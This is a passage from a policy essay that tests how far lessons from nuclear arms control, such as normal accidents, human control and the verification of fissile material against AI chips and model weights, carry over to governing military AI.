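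In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal. He expected the evidence to favor high reliability theory, since there had been no accidental detonation or accidental war. Instead, he found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder that was probably a bear and sounded the sabotage alarm. The alarm triggered the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors until an officer stopped them.

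Backups caused some of the danger. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its early warning radar at Thule, Greenland, partly to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one had detonated and destroyed the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack. Maas makes the same point about monitoring software and automatic tripwires for AI, which add parts that can fail unnoticed and may encourage operators to take more risks.

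No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in more than 80 years, which is the best evidence for the other side. This record is strong evidence against a high rate of such accidents, but weaker evidence against a low one. If the chance had been a constant 1 percent a year, the probability of 80 years without a detonation would still be about 45 percent. At 5 percent a year, it would be under 2 percent.

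Normal accident theory doesn't give a rate of accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites Maas to support the view that severe incidents are inevitable "over time", but a period without severe incidents can't refute a forecast that has no date. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying dangerous designs than for predicting disasters. It still applies to military AI without a catastrophe, because lesser accidents with automated weapons have already happened, as the Patriot cases show.

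### When a person in the loop helps

People deserve some of the credit for the clean record. Fujimoto and Benz recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in September 1983 saw a warning that five American missiles were coming. He judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

Petrov and the Patriot crew both had to judge a machine's warning, but in different situations. Petrov distrusted a new system, and he knew that a real first strike would probably involve far more than five missiles. Doing nothing was also the safe choice if he was right. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming at them and that they would die if they hesitated. In such conditions, a human decision adds little to the machine's classification. Maas calls this habit of deferring to the machine "automation bias."

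Human control can fail because of poor information, even when there is enough time. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and Iranian officials reported more than 150 dead, most of them children. In March *The New York Times* reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible and blamed outdated target data. The building had once been part of a neighboring naval base. Because American forces were using AI to help process targets, critics alleged that AI had selected the school, and members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether it had. The reported preliminary findings did not establish this, so Minab is weak evidence about AI accidents. But if the account of outdated data is right, an officer who carefully checked the target against the same record would still have approved it.

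### "Largely inadequate" or "insufficient alone"?

In 2019 Maas called assurances of meaningful human control "largely inadequate", but his New Orleans paper supports a milder conclusion. He warned regulators in that paper not to rely solely on a person in the loop, who without broader measures may serve mainly to take the blame after an accident. He also wrote that human review can work fairly well as a safeguard when a decision is slow enough for people to notice errors, such as when a court uses an algorithm to inform a prison sentence. Some military decisions are similar, such as planning a strike on a fixed target days in advance, provided that the reviewers have independent and current information.

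Whether human control can prevent accidents also depends on what it requires. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) argues that a binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force is difficult to negotiate but feasible. The Patriot crew would have met a duty that required only that someone press a button. Some advocates want more, including limits on a weapon's targets and on where and for how long it may operate. These limits restrict the machine before a crisis begins, much as Maas recommends, so his objection has less force against them.

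For military AI in general, the evidence supports saying that human control is "insufficient alone" to prevent accidents. The stronger phrase fits systems that give people only seconds to decide and no independent way to check the machine, such as air defenses under attack. The number of such systems may well grow. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there is an AI arms race in the traditional sense, but warns that widespread adoption of military AI could reduce human control in war.

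## How far can the nuclear analogy be trusted in reasoning about AI?

In an argument from analogy, two cases are alike in some respects, one has a further feature, and the conclusion is that the other has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who suggested in 1785 that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Adding up such similarities gives the conclusion only weak support, since having a moon explains little about why Earth has life.

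The philosopher Mary Hesse held that an analogy supports an inference only if the known similarities are causally connected to the inferred feature and nobody has shown that an essential part of the cause is missing from the second case. On this view, a result from nuclear history carries over to military AI only if whatever produced it is present there too. The encyclopedia calls the causal requirement too strict for science in general. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin saw a dozen similarities between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, and correctly predicted from them that metal points would attract lightning. But he could test his prediction with an experiment, whereas nobody can rerun the Cold War with AI in place of nuclear weapons. Getting the cause right therefore matters more here.

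### Can inspectors track AI as they track uranium?

A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Such material is scarce because producing it takes large, expensive plants. It is physical, so inspectors can weigh it, and detectable because it gives off radiation and leaves traces where people have handled it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on all three properties when it seals containers, takes environmental samples and checks a plant's records against the material on site for discrepancies, such as several kilograms of missing plutonium.

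Whether AI is similar depends on which part of it one means:

| | Fissile material | AI software | Trained model weights | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce? | yes | no | costly to train, almost free to copy | yes, while few companies can make them |
| Physical? | yes | no | no | yes |
| Detectable? | yes, by radiation and traces | hardly | hardly | partly, but they emit no radiation |

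The nuclear analogy fails for software. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one, and that a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors left. Continuous monitoring might catch the change, but a harmless update on the eve of a conflict might also set off an alert and convince rivals that the state was cheating.

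A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so few organizations can produce such weights, but anyone who obtains them can copy them. In 2023 someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model on the message board 4chan, although Meta had tried to limit access. Theft is also harder to notice than with plutonium, because the thief leaves the original in place. Developers can also catch up without stealing anything. Open-source equivalents of OpenAI's text model GPT-3 and image generator DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months, respectively.

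The nuclear analogy fits chips best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that inspectors could count chips as they count nuclear material, and that both come from a concentrated supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the NPT, under which members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to states that fail to meet agreed safeguards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves because secret data centers seem hard to find. Lamberth and Scharre add that such controls can tolerate some smuggling, since training a leading model takes a great many chips.

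An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it computes. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a data center holds no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computation. Its alternative is controls built into the chips, which may take several years to develop. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), operators must switch off chips whose use nobody can verify, and inspectors check that they stay off. The politics may be harder than the engineering, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which analyzes chip tracking, inspections and export controls, deliberately leaves legal and sovereignty disputes aside.

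All of this suits a limit on training the largest models much better than a limit on autonomous weapons. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, and a program that recognizes tanks may fit on a small chip inside a drone. For such weapons, Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states regulate what outsiders can see, for example by banning all small armed drones regardless of their software. Several Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missiles, because it was harder to verify which ones carried nuclear warheads. But states would then have to give up weapons they consider harmless along with those they fear.

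### What else separates AI from nuclear weapons?

AI has many civilian uses and no agreed definition. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by Scharre and Lamberth, compares a ban on all military AI to a 19th-century pledge of "no industrialization". Soldiers know what "no gas" means, but governments could argue about whether a program that predicts engine failures counts as AI. This ambiguity weakens Maas's lesson about norms, because a norm needs a clear line. The lesson can still apply, though, since states have restricted poison gas and exploding bullets without restricting chemistry.

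Governments ran the early nuclear weapons programs, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI models. A norm among states would reach those companies only through national law or military purchasing. Armed forces still decide what they deploy, so private development is a bigger problem for controlling the technology than for controlling its use in war. It also makes experts' work harder, because they may have to reveal commercial or military secrets to compare AI safety methods, whereas Cold War strategists could explain the logic of retaliation without giving away the design of a warhead. Hatz reports a similar finding by Jeffrey Ding that, in cooperation on nuclear safety, more complex technologies required more trust between the two sides.

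AI also changes faster than treaties do. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a developer working under a fixed cap on computing power could, after three years, match a result that once took sixteen times as much. A treaty norm may therefore stop restraining anyone while it is still in force. Rapid change can also make governments uncertain, and so more likely to ask experts for advice, but experts can hardly agree on a system that has changed before they finish studying it.

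AI has not caused a catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima. Several authors in Hatz's review stress that governments don't share a view of its dangers, which weakens both norms and expert advice. But shared horror at the bomb was not enough to produce nuclear arms control. In 1946 the American Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Benjamin Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. If he is right, arms control for military AI depends more on a common interest in restraint than on a catastrophe.

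These differences do little to weaken Maas's lesson about accidents. Rapid change gives operators less time to learn a system's faults, and a fault in a general-purpose model could appear in many systems that use it. The lesson also depends less on the nuclear analogy than the other two do. Perrow attributes normal accidents to complexity and tight coupling, and engineers can look for both in an AI system without relying on the nuclear comparison.

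### Is a loose analogy still useful?

Hatz defends the analogy, arguing that many of its uses don't require close similarity. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that explicitly draw on the nuclear domain to discuss AI governance, then searched their reference lists for more. She sorted the 43 works she kept by the problem they address. Some study the early years of a transformative technology, including the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed. Others deal with security strategy, international institutions and agreements, or safety regulation within a country.

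She found that these authors draw concepts, warnings and a wider range of options from nuclear history. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states avoid bidding for AI dominance because rivals could sabotage the attempt. The Baruch Plan serves as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. The plan also makes radical ideas easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered handing control of atomic energy to an international body.

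Her selection somewhat favors this result. She excluded works that make no recommendations or that discuss the analogy without engaging sufficiently with a nuclear case or theory, so a critic who dismissed the comparison in a few pages would not have been among the 43.

The defense of the nuclear analogy works best when the analogy is used to identify policy options, because a single case in which serious people considered a policy shows that it is thinkable. Concepts also transfer fairly well from nuclear weapons to AI, but it is easy to slip from using a concept to making a prediction. Pietsch distinguishes these two kinds of analogical reasoning in *A causal approach to analogy*. The concept of "mutual assured AI malfunction" is useful for asking whether each side could find and disable the other's systems in time, but the survival of nuclear deterrence is no evidence that they could.

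Warnings are a harder case for Hatz, because a warning is a prediction. Anyone who infers from the Baruch Plan that China would reject an American-led AI monopoly assumes that the same cause will operate again. That is quite plausible, since distrust of a rival's monopoly has little to do with physics, but only because the politics are closely similar. Hatz also counts it as a valuable lesson when a nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI. In such cases, nuclear history only raises the question, and the evidence comes from studying AI.

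### How Maas came to treat such comparisons

Critics also worry that an analogy can give people a misleading picture of AI before any argument begins. Maas addressed this problem in *AI is Like…*, his 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI. He collected 55 comparisons, from brains to electricity, and noted what each leads policymakers to emphasize. Nuclear weapons are his example of AI as a "critical strategic asset", a picture that draws attention to proliferation and races between states. His 2019 article used both this picture and that of AI as a complex adaptive system, to which normal accidents belong.

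He cites a 2011 experiment on how much such metaphors matter. People who read a description of crime as a "beast" tended to recommend law enforcement, while those who read about a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. But most of the second group still favored law enforcement.

It is hard to argue about AI only from the details of the systems, because forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet usually rest on some comparison, even if the forecaster doesn't mention it. Maas observes that seemingly neutral definitions steer policy too. He concludes that there is no "correct" metaphor for AI, and that people should ask what a comparison highlights, what it hides, and which other comparisons would fit the same features. This position is more cautious than his 2019 article, which drew its lessons from one precedent, though he doesn't retract those lessons.

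### What would other precedents suggest?

Nuclear arms control is also a single history. Dozens of states made their own decisions about the bomb, but those decisions were far from independent, because all were made under the same two superpowers and, after 1968, the same treaty.

A related complaint is that nuclear weapons are a favorable case. Whether they are depends on what makes arms control difficult. CNAS distinguishes the desirability of arms control, which is low when a weapon is militarily valuable, from its feasibility, which depends on clear rules, the ability to comply and verify, and the number of states that must agree. Nuclear weapons are a hard case for desirability, so Maas can reasonably take some encouragement from them. They are an easier case for feasibility, because few states could build them and inspectors could track the nuclear material.

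Biological weapons resemble AI more closely than nuclear weapons do in that the same methods serve medicine and warfare, and a small laboratory is easy to hide. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 nevertheless bans these weapons outright. It provides for no inspections, though a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. The United States had already renounced its own program in 1969, when officials saw little military use for it. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 2001, the United States rejected a proposed verification system. On this precedent, states might well agree to ban a kind of military AI that they don't much want, but a determined government could cheat for years.

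Scharre and Lamberth consider the weapons of the industrial age the closest precedent for military AI. Leading military powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss limits on them. Outright bans generally held up better in war than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. For example, before sinking a merchant ship, submarine crews were supposed to surface, give warning and take the ship's crew aboard. Germany at first tried to comply in the First World War, but this exposed its submarines to attack by even lightly armed ships. A duty to keep human control over autonomous weapons would likewise permit the weapon and regulate its use. If an enemy's automated systems react faster, commanders will be under similar pressure to ignore that duty.

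This wider record supports Maas's lessons less than the nuclear record does. CNAS finds that an agreement's legal status has little bearing on its success, and that states show restraint mainly because they fear that others will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which also found that compliance with the laws of war depended on reciprocity. CNAS does not list expert communities among the conditions for success. Still, many of the successful bans concern weapons of little military value, so the bans may have had less effect than they seem to have had.

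### Do analogies improve judgment?

Leaders reason from analogies, sometimes with grave results. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to examine whether American officials drew on history to decide to intervene in Vietnam or only to justify the decision. He concluded that three comparisons, with the Korean War, the 1938 Munich agreement and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, can explain their choices. He also argued that policymakers often use analogies poorly.

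Part of the problem is that a new situation mostly reminds people of past cases with similar characters and settings, even when the causes differ. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) report this in *Reviving inert knowledge*, though experts seem less prone to it. Vietnam easily brought Korea to mind because both were Asian countries with a communist north. AI brings the bomb to mind just as easily because both involve a powerful new technology, alarmed scientists and two rival great powers.

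Experiments suggest that using analogies more systematically can improve forecasts. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) gave experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, and asked them to choose among three to six possible outcomes for each. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Some experts simply made a prediction. Others listed similar cases, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the options. The researchers then used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. Random guesses would have been right 28 percent of the time, unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, and forecasts from the structured method were right 46 percent of the time.

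Forecasts were much more accurate when experts thought of more than one analogy. Experts who thought of only one were right 38 percent of the time, hardly better than the 34 percent for those who looked for analogies and found none. With two or more, accuracy rose to 56 percent, and to 60 percent when experts also had direct experience of the closest case, though the last figure rests on only 23 forecasts. The researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random, and people who can recall several similar cases may simply know more. The study also covered only eight disputes, none of which resembles decades of arms control. Even so, the results give little reason to trust a forecast about AI that relies on the nuclear case alone.

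### Checks for a careful user

Suppose a government cites the NPT in support of the Secure Chips Agreement. Someone who wanted to know how much weight the comparison can bear would ask:

1. How much does the conclusion claim? It takes far less similarity to show that chip controls deserve study than to show that they would keep military AI from spreading.
2. What produced the result in the nuclear case? If inspectors and superpower pressure did most of the work, a treaty that copies the NPT's wording without them has left out the cause.
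3. Is that cause present for AI? Officials can count chips, but they can't yet see what the chips compute, and Washington and Beijing would both have to want the agreement.
4. Which other cases are relevant? It is best to list them before settling on a forecast, and to include failures. Maas mentions the American export controls of the 1990s, whose thresholds for "high-performance computers" treated the technology as far too static.
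5. What does the comparison hide? Here it hides stolen weights, more efficient training methods and weapons that need only ordinary chips.
6. Can anyone test part of the idea directly? Nobody can run a trial treaty, but governments could track a few thousand chips for a year and see how many they lose.
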